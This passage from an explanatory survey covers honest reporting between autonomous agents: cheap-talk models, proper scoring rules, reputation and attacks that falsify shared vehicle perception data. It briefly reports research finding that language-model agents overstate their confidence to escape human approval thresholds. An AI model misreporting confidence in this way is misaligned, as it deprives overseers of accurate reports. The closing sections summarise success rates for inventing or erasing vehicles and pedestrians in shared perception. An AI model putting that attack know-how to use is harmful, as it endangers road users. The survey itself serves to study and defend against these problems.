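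Now suppose the car has a sensor that identifies the need correctly 70% of the time. If a van that needs no gap falsely reports a need of 50 or 100 metres, the sensor will contradict it 70% of the time and the car will open 50 metres. The other 30% of the time, the car will open 65. Both gaps are closer than 0 to the 33 metres the van prefers, so the van now gains by lying. The car can no longer believe the report and has to rely on its sensor, which raises its typical error from 20 metres to 27.

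The sensor makes lying safer because it pulls the car's action back towards the truth, so the van no longer risks getting a far longer gap than it wants. But the van can't predict exactly what the sensor will show, which gives it some reason to be more precise if it dislikes risk. Moreno de Barreda proves that with squared losses, the first effect, which favours lying, is stronger than the second.

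A good enough sensor makes up for the lost reports. In another of her examples, the state can take any value, the bias is equivalent to 5 metres, and the sensor's errors are normally distributed. When the standard deviation of those errors is below about 9 metres, the sender reveals nothing, but the receiver hardly needs the report. When it is above about 17 metres, the receiver is slightly worse off than with no sensor. Promising not to look doesn't easily solve this, because the sender knows that the receiver always gains by looking after the report arrives. A car whose view is blocked doesn't have this problem, because it can't look.

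The result applies when the receiver's evidence duplicates the sender's and lying carries no penalty. Moreno de Barreda cites an earlier model by Olszewski in which the sender wants to appear honest, and the receiver's information makes the sender more truthful because the receiver can check the sender's statements against it.

### A sender that commits to a policy

Farokhi, Teixeira and Langbort (2014), in *Estimation with Strategic Sensors*, obtain more encouraging results under different assumptions. The state follows a normal distribution, so it has no upper or lower limit. The sender's bias is also random, with an average of zero, and the receiver knows its distribution but not its current value. The receiver may also have a side channel, a second source that is honest but noisy. In one example, a shopkeeper under-reports travel times to a navigation app so that it sends more drivers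 past the shop.

Their sender also commits to a policy, a rule for choosing a message based on the state and the sender's bias. The receiver interprets each message in light of that policy, so if the sender changes the policy, the interpretation changes too. Crawford and Sobel's sender can't commit in this way. It chooses its message after seeing the state, and it can depart from any rule without the receiver noticing.

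Commitment alone would make the van completely honest. The car would know how much the van's policy exaggerated and would subtract that amount, so the van could never gain its 4 metres, and a vague policy would only add error. The receiver can't make this correction when the sender's bias is random, because it doesn't know how much to subtract.

In the equilibrium that Farokhi and colleagues find, the message is a weighted sum of the state and the bias, sometimes with noise added. In the simplest case, the state and the bias are unrelated and equally variable, and there is no side channel. The sender then gives the state about 1.6 times as much weight as the bias, and the message reduces the variance of the receiver's error to 28% of what it was. The sender has to include some truth because the receiver would discard a message that contained none, and its estimate would not move towards the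 sender's goal. Even if the value that the sender wants the receiver to believe is unrelated to the true state, the same formula gives a message that reduces the variance to 72% of what it was.

When the state changes over time, the receiver's best response can be a Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. A message that is a weighted sum of state and bias has the same mathematical form as a reading from an imperfect sensor, so the receiver can track the sender's bias along with the state. At each step, it predicts both, corrects the predictions with the side channel's measurement, and then corrects them again with the sender's message.

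For this to work, the receiver has to know the sender's policy and how the bias tends to change. The model also assumes that both agents care only about the current step, which excludes a sender that builds up trust to exploit it later. A manufacturer whose cars all run the same inspected software comes fairly close to committing to a policy, unlike an agent that composes each message afresh.

### More senders can make the estimate worse

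Farokhi and colleagues also consider several senders that report at the same time. Each knows the state exactly and has its own independent bias, and the receiver averages the reports. If the senders were honest but noisy, more of them would always help. With strategic senders it depends on what each one assumes about the others. The table shows how much of the receiver's original error variance remains, using their formulas for the simplest case:

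| Number of senders | Each chooses its policy independently | Each assumes the others will copy its policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 | 79% | 8% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% |

When ten senders choose their reports independently, each report counts for only a tenth of the average. To compensate, each sender gives its bias ten times as much weight, relative to the state, as it would alone. The independent biases partly cancel in the average, but the extra weight more than offsets this, and with a hundred senders the receiver learns almost nothing.

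Senders that copy one another all use the same policy, though each still has its own bias. A sender that expects the rest to match any change it makes has little reason to exaggerate more, because all the reports would become less informative. The biases then cancel out, as noise in honest reports would. But this is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, since one sender might gain by changing its policy alone. The result for independent senders is also limited, because Farokhi and colleagues allowed those senders only policies that are weighted sums.

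A receiver facing ten independent senders would do better to commit in advance to reading only one report, which would bring the remaining variance back to 28%. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) describes a laboratory experiment with a result similar to the independent case. Two senders with private preferences reported to one receiver, and over time they exaggerated more and communication broke down.

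The receiver can do better if it knows in which direction each sender is biased. Moreno de Barreda describes a model by Krishna and Morgan in which a decision-maker consults experts one after another about a single quantity. If the experts are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker gains nothing by listening to the most biased one. Two vans from the same delivery company that both want longer gaps would be an example of such experts.

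Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when a decision has more than one dimension, two senders can generally reveal everything, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose the car has to choose both a gap and a speed. One sender wants too long a gap but has no bias about speed, and another wants too high a speed but has no bias about the gap. The car can take the speed from the first sender and the gap from the second, because neither has a reason to lie about the part the car uses.

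The same method works if each sender is biased about both quantities. The car lets each sender move its decision only at right angles to that sender's bias, where lying would take the decision further from the sender's goal. An earlier version of Battaglini's paper shows that, with squared losses and simultaneous reports, this works for two senders if their biases don't lie along the same line. The car therefore needs to know the direction of each bias, but not its size, and it needs two senders that don't collude.

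### Receivers that take reports literally

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) changes the model by making a fraction α of receivers naive, meaning they act on whatever number the sender reports. The sender doesn't know which kind of receiver it faces. If the state has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports x + b/α.

Suppose half of all cars are naive and the van wants a gap 4 metres longer than it needs. It then reports 8 metres more than it needs. Other cars subtract the 8 and learn the exact need, but naive cars open a gap 8 metres too long, which is 4 metres more than the van wants. The van doesn't exaggerate further because that would make the naive cars' gap even longer. With fewer naive cars, the van would exaggerate more. If only a quarter were naive, it would add 16 metres.

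The van's need has an upper limit of 100 metres, and the van can't report a larger number. Vans with the greatest needs therefore all send roughly the same report. If half the cars are naive, Ottaviani and Squintani's formula gives exact reports for needs up to about 90 metres and a single vague report above that. If every car were strategic, a car could learn only which of four ranges contained the need.

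Teaching naive receivers to be suspicious can reduce how much everyone learns, because in this equilibrium both naive and strategic receivers do better when more receivers are naive. If all the cars were naive, the van would get the gap it wanted and each car would be wrong by at most 4 metres, compared with a typical error of 11.5 metres when all are strategic. Ottaviani and Squintani suggest reducing the sender's bias instead. This makes reports more informative and shrinks the exaggeration b/α, so naive receivers are misled less.

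The designer of a self-driving car can decide how literally it should interpret reports from other agents. If a sender's bias is small and known, granting its request may be better than trying to outguess it. However, this rule is safe only while the bias stays small, and a hostile sender could exploit it immediately.

### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a computer showed the sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all equally likely. The sender either sent the receiver one of these numbers as a message or chose a set of them from which the computer picked one at random to send. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most when the action matched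 the true number, while senders earned the most when it exceeded the true number by an amount d, and both players knew d. After each round, both players saw the true number. No two students played each other more than once.

Cai and Wang measured how much information passed between the players by correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The table gives the correlation in the most informative equilibrium, followed by the one they observed:

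| Difference in aims, d | True number and message | Message and action | True number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, communication became less informative as the players' aims diverged. But except at the smallest difference, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in equilibrium. At a difference of 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, senders exaggerated but their messages were still informative. The average true number behind the message "5" was 3.25.

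The receivers didn't benefit from this. At a difference of 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points a round, but could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9 points, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. The receivers would have done better to treat each message as evidence and work out what it usually meant, as with the sender's track record in the lorry example. Players showed no clear sign of learning to do so over a session of 31 rounds.

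Cai and Wang attribute this overcommunication to differences in strategic sophistication. Some senders always told the truth and some receivers always believed them, while others thought a step or two further ahead. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, examined whether it comes from a preference for honesty or from limited strategic thinking. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages in the strategic setting were best responses to the sender's beliefs, so many honest senders may have expected honesty to benefit them. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, report that language models playing the sender also reveal more than the equilibrium allows.

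### When the receiver doesn't know what the sender wants

The van example suits the theory well because the conflict is mild, the quantity is continuous, and the car may have a good idea of how much extra room vans tend to ask for. The theory is harder to apply to many other encounters between agents, because the receiver may not even know which way a stranger is biased.

This uncertainty does not always reduce what the receiver learns. Moreno de Barreda cites several models in which the sender conveys more information when the receiver is unsure of the sender's preferences, because the receiver then reacts less strongly to each message. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the sender is either unbiased or biased upwards. The receiver can learn low states exactly, because a biased sender has no reason to imitate an unbiased one that reports a low state.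 Similarly, a car could believe a van that reports a small need without knowing whether the van is biased.

A few self-interested senders can do much more damage when only two reports are possible. Suppose again that a stopped vehicle may be hidden behind a lorry, and that 10% of senders want the approaching car to stop whether or not a vehicle is there. If there were any chance that the car would stop after the report "vehicle", all of these senders would send it. The probability of a vehicle given that report would then be only 0.87%, below the 2% at which the car should stop. In equilibrium, the car therefore drives on after every such report, so the self-interested senders gain nothing and the car loses the benefit of the honest senders' reports. Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 50. The car's expected loss per approach is then 0.05, the same as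 with no reports, compared with 0.013 if all senders were honest.

If a saboteur gains exactly what the receiver loses, its cheap talk can't help the receiver in any equilibrium. The saboteur could always send random reports, which would leave the receiver no better off than having no reports, so it would never settle for an equilibrium in which the receiver did better. A Byzantine sender may not follow an equilibrium at all. It might report the top interval when the gap it needs is tiny, and the receiver can't use the sender's interests to predict how often it will do this.

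Vehicles that meet only once may also misunderstand each other because they expect different equilibria, and even the simple van model has several. If the van uses four ranges and the car expects two, the car will misread the report. People can sometimes reach a shared understanding through experience, but two cars that meet once have no time to do so. A published standard could fix the meaning of the messages in advance. The same programs may also have interacted thousands of times in other vehicles, so a car could have good evidence about the other manufacturer's software even if it has none about the particular vehicle.

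### When a stated intention is credible

Cheap talk can also be about what the sender intends to do. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) criticises economists both for assuming that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and for dismissing it as never credible. The credibility of a stated intention depends on how far the agents' interests coincide.

Suppose two robots are carrying a table towards a pillar and must pass it on the same side. If one announces "left" and the other believes it, the first robot's best choice is to go left. Game theorists call such an announcement self-committing. The first robot would also have no reason to announce "left" if it meant to go right. The second robot can therefore act on the message at once, even though the message isn't binding.

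An announcement can be self-committing and still be weak evidence. Suppose two robots can each help lift a heavy crate or do a small job alone, and lifting together is best for both. A robot that tries to lift alone achieves nothing, but it leaves the tools free for the other. So even a robot that has decided to do the small job gains by announcing "I'll lift", because a listener that believes it will try to lift and leave it the tools. The announcement is useful only if the listener already has some reason to think the speaker expects cooperation.

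Talk only partly helps agents coordinate when each wants a different outcome. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talk made it more likely that exactly one would enter, but it could not guarantee this if their interests conflicted even slightly.

Two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge have a similar problem. Suppose the driver who crosses first gains 2, the one who waits gains 1, and both gain nothing if they make the same choice. Suppose also that neither has priority and they can't communicate. In the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each driver goes with probability 2/3, so the probability that exactly one goes is about 44%.

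Now suppose both cars announce "go" or "wait" at the same moment. If the announcements differ, the cars act on them, and if they match, the cars choose as before. Each car announces "go" 80% of the time, because it would rather be first, and the chance that exactly one goes rises to 62%. A second round of announcements raises it only to 66%, and more rounds can't raise it above two-thirds. Each round also uses up time. A rule fixed in advance, such as giving priority to the car nearer the bridge, would settle which car goes first without announcements, provided both cars can tell which is nearer.

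## Can honest reporting be made to pay?

A cheap-talk message has no direct effect on its sender's payoff, whether it is true or false. A receiver that later learns the truth can change this by rewarding the sender according to how accurate the report was. Although the reward comes after the receiver has acted, a sender that expects it has a reason to report honestly.

### A payment that favours the true belief

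An obvious reward for accuracy can encourage a sender to misreport its beliefs. Suppose a sender reports a probability r that a stopped vehicle is behind the lorry, and earns r if there is one and 1 − r if there isn't. A sender that believes the probability is 30% expects to earn 0.3r + 0.7(1 − r), or 0.7 − 0.4r, so it does best by reporting 0 rather than 0.3.

Under a proper scoring rule, a sender with no other stake expects to earn the most by reporting its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and fine the sender (r − x)². A sender with belief p then expects a fine of:

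p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. Reporting r instead of p therefore raises the expected fine by (r − p)², which is zero only when r = p. Adding a fixed fee can turn the fine into a positive payment without changing the best report.

A software agent can be rewarded for honest reporting during training. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, points out that a proper score can be calculated from just the report and the eventual outcome, so the developer never has to know the true probability.

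### A sender with a stake in the decision

The proof assumes that the sender cares only about its score. Suppose instead that the sender also gains if the receiver acts, and that the receiver acts on any report of 0.5 or more. If the sender believes the probability is 0.3, the smallest lie that works is to report 0.5. This raises its expected fine by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 times the scale of the score, which is the number by which the receiver multiplies every fine. To deter the lie, the scale must be at least 25 times the sender's gain.

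A sender that believes 0.45 loses less by lying, so deterring it takes a scale of 400 times the stake. No finite scale deters every such lie, but the remaining lies come from senders whose beliefs are close to the threshold, where a wrong decision harms the receiver least.

The problem is much harder for the car at the lorry, because it stops at a probability of only 2%. A sender that believes the probability is 0.1% and wants the car to stop has to exaggerate by 1.9 percentage points. This costs the sender 0.00036 times the scale on average, so to deter it the scale must be about 2,770 times the stake. If getting through the junction first is worth 5 cents, the scale is about $140. An honest sender that reported 0.1% would owe nearly all of the $140 in the one case in a thousand when a vehicle was there.

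The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, would do better here. It fines the sender in proportion to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the sender gave to what happened, which punishes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The fine needs a scale of only about 62 times the stake, and the unlucky honest sender would owe about $21. But a sender that reported a probability of exactly 0 and was wrong would owe an unlimited sum.

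The receiver can also expect senders to exaggerate and raise its threshold for acting. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives an example with the quadratic rule, in which the receiver should act at a probability of 0.4 and the sender gains 0.09 times the rule's scale if the receiver acts. The receiver announces that it will act only on reports of 0.7 or more. A sender that believes 0.4 would lose (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 times the scale by reporting 0.7, exactly what it would gain. Senders with lower beliefs would lose more than they gain, so they don't exaggerate to reach the threshold, while those between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7. The receiver therefore makes the same decisions as it would if it could see the senders' beliefs.

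With this method, the car at the lorry could use a scale of only 4 times the stake and stop at reports of 52% or more. But it would have to know the stake, which would have to be the same for every sender. If a sender with no stake honestly reported 10%, the car would drive on when it should stop. The exaggerated reports would also mislead other cars that took them literally. Under the quadratic rule, no threshold works if the stake exceeds the largest fine for pretending, which is 0.36 times the scale in Lovén and Tarkoma's example.

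Language-model agents face this conflict when their stated confidence determines whether they may act without human approval. Lovén, Do and colleagues proved in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) that rewarding both accurate confidence and independent action leads an agent to overstate its confidence on tasks just below the approval threshold. Their experiment with 540 configurations, which generated several outputs and kept the best, confirmed all five of their hypotheses, and the results held for two more families of open models.

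### Cancelling the sender's interest

If the receiver knows what the sender gains from each decision, it can subtract that gain from the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this a compensation rule:

payment = S(r, x) − b(d(r), x)

Here S is a proper score, d(r) is the decision the receiver takes after report r, and b is the sender's gain from that decision when the outcome is x. The sender's payment and gain add up to S, because the payment subtracts b. Boutilier proved that a payment makes honesty optimal for every belief if and only if it has this form.

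In his example, a mayor must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it. Suppose the kickback is worth 10, the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 0.5 or more, and the quadratic score has a scale of 100. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 can report 0.5, which lowers the expected score by 4 but earns the kickback of 10. If the mayor deducts 10 from the score whenever she rents the hall, the deduction cancels the kickback, and the forecaster is 4 worse off for lying.

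The decision-maker can keep her threshold private. She only needs to announce the score and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

But the forecaster may refuse to take part, since an honest forecast of rain now triggers a deduction. In this example, a fixed fee of 35 would make taking part worthwhile whatever the forecaster believed. Because the deduction removes the motive to lie, the mayor could also reduce the scale to 1, and the fee would fall to 10.25.

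A small scale is risky if the mayor is unsure of the forecaster's interests. Suppose she knows each of the forecaster's gains to within a range of width δ and deducts the midpoint. Boutilier shows that lying can then gain the forecaster at most δ. Under the quadratic rule with scale β, the forecast will differ from the true belief by at most √(δ/β). If δ is 4 and β is 100, this limit is 0.2, and quadrupling β halves it. Boutilier suggests making the score steepest near the thresholds where the mayor's decision changes, since a lie that doesn't change her decision does her no harm.

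The scale can shrink in proportion to how precisely the car at the lorry knows the stake. If the car knows the stake to within a tenth of its value, the scale can fall from 2,770 to 277 times the stake. But the car rarely knows how much of a hurry a stranger is in.

### Risk, delay and a stake in the event

A risk-averse sender may misreport its belief even if it has no interest in the decision. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and earns 100[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected 81.25. Reporting 50% earns 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers the certain 75.

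If the receiver knows how much the sender dislikes risk, it can adjust the payments to restore honesty. Liu and Saona looked for rules that work at every level of risk aversion in their model. Apart from reports of complete certainty, these rules can reward the sender only for naming the more likely outcome. Such rules are no use to a car that has to distinguish 0.1% from 2%. Paying the sender in chances to win a fixed prize can solve this, because the sender then maximises its probability of winning.

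Delay can distort reports too. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study payments that arrive as soon as the outcome is known. Suppose Alice leads a best-of-three series 1–0 and each remaining match is even, giving her a 75% chance of winning the series. She could win it after the second match but could lose it only after the third. A forecaster who values the earlier payment 10% more than the later one does best by reporting 76.2%. Data from a real forecasting tournament gave strong evidence of such distortions. The effect should be tiny when the outcome is known within seconds.

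A sender may also care about the event itself. For example, a delivery firm that loses money when a road is blocked may want its largest payments to come when that happens, so it may overstate the probability. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows that one further choice between two lotteries can reveal whether such a sender's reported probability was too high or too low. The method works only if the receiver can make the event more or less likely, which is impossible if the question is whether a vehicle is already behind the lorry.

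### When the report or the action changes the evidence

A forecast about joint action can help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a car approaching a narrow bridge reports the probability that it will cross first. The other car is more likely to wait if that forecast is higher, so the true probability is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% is exactly right, but its expected quadratic fine is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 100% makes the true probability 80% and lowers the expected fine to 0.2.

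*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that strictly proper scoring rules can reward this kind of manipulation and found a simple class of rules that avoids it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) showed that, for yes-or-no events where the forecast has only a bounded influence, some rules bring the best report as close as desired to one that is accurate once published, but that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

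Some forecasts can't be accurate, such as a collision warning that makes the receiver brake and so prevents the collision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, recommend asking for conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a collision if the car drives on and the probability if it brakes. Both can be correct, but ordinary proper scoring rules may still fail because the sender can steer the receiver towards one action or the other. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the receiver's action, one of their remedies is that the receiver pays the sender according to how well the decision turns out, plus a proper score.

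A report about the present avoids this difficulty, because whether the vehicle is behind the lorry doesn't depend on what the sender reports. But the receiver's action may still prevent it from checking the report. If the car takes another road after every warning, it will discover false all-clears but never false alarms, so senders can raise false alarms with little risk of being caught.

Decision markets, in which forecasters predict the results of several possible actions, have the same problem because only one action is taken. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes the established solution, in which the receiver chooses at random, gives every action some chance, and divides each payment by the probability of the action it took. A car could ignore one warning in a hundred and multiply the fines in those cases by a hundred. But it would then deliberately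 drive on when a vehicle might be there, which few manufacturers would accept. A roadside camera or a later car could check the spot more safely.

### Lies that cost something

Lying can have drawbacks for the liar even if nobody pays for accuracy. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists penalties after random checks, the effort of falsifying evidence, and people's dislike of lying. He adds these to Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model as a cost that grows faster as the lie gets bigger.

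The van in the earlier example needs a gap of up to 100 metres and wants 4 metres more than it needs. Suppose its penalty for overstating its need by some distance equals its loss from getting a gap that misses its ideal by the same distance. In one equilibrium that follows from Kartik's formulas, a van that needs 30 metres asks for 34, and the car subtracts 4 and opens 30. The van takes the penalty for lying and still gets only the gap it needs, but if it asked for 30, the car would open only about 26.

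Vans that need more than about 94 metres all ask for 100, because they can't exaggerate any further. Kartik proved that some vagueness at the top of the range remains however large the penalty for lying. Even so, the car's typical error falls to about 0.4 metres, from 11.5 metres in the best equilibrium with no penalty.

Eilat and Neeman (2023) distinguish lying from deceiving, and the van that asks for 34 metres lies without deceiving anyone. They also cite extensive experimental evidence that people are averse to lying in itself. There is less reason to assume that software is. Fabricating a lidar scan that obeys the laws of physics takes work, but once a program can do it, each further lie takes very little effort. Whatever discourages lying must also grow stronger with the size of the lie, or the receiver can't work out how much to subtract.

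### Trust that a sender can spend

A sender that expects to meet the receiver again may be honest to protect its reputation. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how an agent whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and when the agent benefits from exploiting that credibility.

Suppose a sender gains 1 at each meeting where the receiver believes it, and there is always a 99% chance of another meeting. Future trust is then worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 to the sender. If one lie would destroy that trust, the sender should stay honest unless the lie gains it more than 99. It might therefore report honestly on a hundred parking spaces and then lie about one motorway merge where it has more to gain. It also has no reason to protect its reputation at a meeting it knows is the last.

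A good record can't expose a sender that reports honestly until one valuable lie becomes available. If 1% of senders behave this way, a thousand true reports leave the probability that a given sender is one of them at 1%, because an honest sender would have sent the same reports. The record rules out only habitual liars, so a receiver should be wary of relying on it when a lie would gain the sender far more than any earlier one could have.

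Two cars that meet only once can still use reputation if they share a public record. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) models a patient sender that meets a new receiver each time. Every receiver sees all earlier messages, actions and outcomes. The sender always wants the receiver to take a "high" action, which is right for the receiver only when the state is high. The receivers don't know how much the sender dislikes lying.

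If the state is high 30% of the time, a sender that always tells the truth and is always believed gets the high action 30% of the time. Pei's formula shows that a sender with no dislike of lying can get it nearly 60% of the time in its best equilibrium. This requires receivers to think it possible that the sender dislikes lying almost enough to be honest. Nearly half of the high actions are then mistakes, about as many as the receivers will accept. One lie doesn't reveal the sender's type, because even the type that most dislikes lying sometimes lies. The sender can therefore use up its reputation by lying and rebuild it by telling the truth, so a public record can limit lying without ending it.

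### Payment between strangers on the road

Payment and reputation needn't take any of the car's 100 milliseconds, even though the outcome arrives too late to help it decide. The car only has to know that an agreed rule covers the sender. Two agents that have never met can't negotiate such a rule as they approach a junction, so a manufacturer or road operator would have to set it up beforehand, record the outcomes and collect the fines.

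It would also have to stop senders from lying, abandoning their bad record and starting again under a new identity. If new identities are free, receivers must trust newcomers no more than known liars, which also penalises honest newcomers. A deposit would make a new identity expensive, but to enforce the quadratic rule in the lorry case, it would have to cover a fine of about $140 for a sender whose stake is 5 cents.

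Incentives for honest reporting are easier to apply to software agents that work for one company, because the company can give them lasting identities and rerun the tests that an agent reported as passed. But a fine after deployment may affect only the agent's operator, unless the operator retrains or replaces the agent in response.

A saboteur may value a crash more than any fine or deposit. Payment can still make other senders' reports more useful by reducing the number of liars. In the earlier example, the car had to disregard reports of "vehicle" because 10% of senders always sent them. If nine-tenths of those liars were self-interested and payment made them honest, only 1% of senders would still lie. The same report would then raise the probability of a vehicle to 4.6%, and the car should stop.

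## How can false shared sensor data make a vehicle act wrongly?

If fines can't deter a saboteur, the harm it does depends on how far its data can change what another vehicle perceives and does.

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* (2026) describes the agency's demonstration at a 2025 congress in Atlanta. A roadside camera detected a pedestrian crossing in front of an emergency vehicle. An automated car approaching from behind that vehicle couldn't see the pedestrian, but it received the detection by radio and yielded smoothly. In the scenarios the agency simulated, sharing detections reduced collisions with pedestrians by up to 98%. But a convincing false message would also make the car yield to a pedestrian who doesn't exist.

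### What a false contribution can change

In early fusion, vehicles share raw lidar points, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider impractical because it takes so much bandwidth. An attacker can add points to the shared data where there is no vehicle, but can't delete the points that honest vehicles recorded. When Zhang and colleagues tried in 2023 to erase a vehicle by sending points showing bare ground in its place, they succeeded only 5% of the time. To erase a vehicle more reliably, an attacker has to add points that confuse the detector.

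In intermediate fusion, false numbers in a feature map can strengthen or weaken the evidence at any spot the map covers, which can make a vehicle appear, disappear or show up in the wrong place. The honest vehicles' features counteract this, but the neural network that merges the maps doesn't have to weight each vehicle equally, and one strong false signal can outweigh several honest ones. The maps that Zhang, Zhang and Mao studied cover about 140,000 locations, while a list of detected objects needs only a few numbers for each object.

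In late fusion, where vehicles share lists of detected objects, a sender can easily add a false entry. Erasing a vehicle is much harder, because leaving it off one list doesn't remove it from the others. Changing a vehicle's reported position is easy, because the software that merges the lists usually treats two boxes with a large overlap as the same vehicle and keeps the one with the higher stated confidence, so a confident false box can replace the correct one.

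Omitting an object can still do harm if only the attacker can see where it is. If the attacker reports that its sensors cover the space behind a lorry but lists nothing there, the receiver may conclude that the space is clear.

### What vehicles share in 2026

The main European and American standards for sharing perception deal with detected objects, so they are forms of late fusion. The current European standard is the ETSI specification of June 2023. Its American counterpart is SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), where V2X means "vehicle-to-everything".

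The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium is a European industry association of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers and research organisations. Its *Features* (2025) specifies that a car with suitable sensors should regularly broadcast the objects it perceives and pass what it receives to its automated driving system. Manufacturers may choose which of these features to build.

Limited radio capacity favours short messages. The US communications regulator (FCC) has kept 30 megahertz of spectrum for communication between vehicles and with the roadside. Under the European specification, each car chooses which objects to report based on their estimated value for road safety and the channel's capacity.

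Most systems in use today do something simpler than shared perception. CINEA, the European Union's infrastructure agency, counts over 2,000 roadside and other stations in operation, for uses such as warning drivers of roadworks and advising them what speed to drive to reach a traffic light while it is green. The 2026 protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, includes warnings of local hazards, according to the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD*.

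The United States is funding a $60 million programme in Arizona, Texas and Utah. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes demonstrations in Texas and Utah in July and August 2026 that covered red-light warnings, priority for emergency vehicles and the safety of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The sites must pass these demonstrations to receive funding for the next phase.

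China has built more than 11,000 roadside units, but TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) estimates that only about 4% of the country's vehicles could communicate with them in 2025. The country is still adding standards. Newly Possible's wiki *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists five that the industry ministry published in November 2026, including requirements for roadside computing devices and for managing security certificates.

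Attacks on feature maps therefore target a technology that researchers favour but these standards don't yet describe. This is only partly reassuring, because the standards do describe object lists, which are easier to falsify.

### An attacker with valid credentials

Under the Consortium's specification, each vehicle signs its messages with a certificate and checks that its own sensors' perceptions are plausible before sending them. An attacker that controls an enrolled vehicle can skip the plausibility check and send false data with a valid signature. The specification also has vehicles change their certificates, which makes it harder for a receiver to build a record of any one sender.

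Zhang, Zhang and Mao assume an attacker that controls the sensors, software and radio of at least one participating vehicle. The attacker alters only its own data and doesn't interfere with messages between other vehicles. It knows the perception network because its own car carries a copy, but it doesn't know what software the victim uses to track other vehicles, predict their paths or plan its own.

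An attacker must send false data within the round of 50 to 100 milliseconds, before the victim merges the data, and so must commit to it without seeing what the honest vehicles will send in that round. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 89 milliseconds to generate false feature maps, so they prepared each round's data during the round before. By 2026, generation took about 36 milliseconds on a server with a modern graphics processor, which fits within a single round.

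### Inventing and erasing vehicles

The first attack designed for feature maps, by Tu and colleagues, was indiscriminate. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced it, it added an average of 56 false objects to each frame (one round's picture of the scene), many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. When they aimed it at one particular place, it succeeded only 14 to 22% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues wanted an attacker to be able to choose the place, which matters because a phantom vehicle can block a junction only if it appears in the right lane. They tested their attacks on 211 traffic scenarios, mostly simulated. The table gives the success rates in simulation, where every target was within 30 metres of the victim:

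| What the vehicles share | Inventing a vehicle | Erasing a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Lists of objects (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Inserting a fake vehicle counted as a success if the detected vehicle overlapped the intended position at all, so many of the fake vehicles were somewhat out of place. The attacks needed only one dishonest vehicle, and adding a second raised the success rates by only 2 to 5%. The attacks still worked at least 60% of the time when a tenth of all messages were lost. Pedestrians, whom shared perception is most meant to protect, were easier to erase than vehicles because they reflect few laser points and the detector is already less certain of them.

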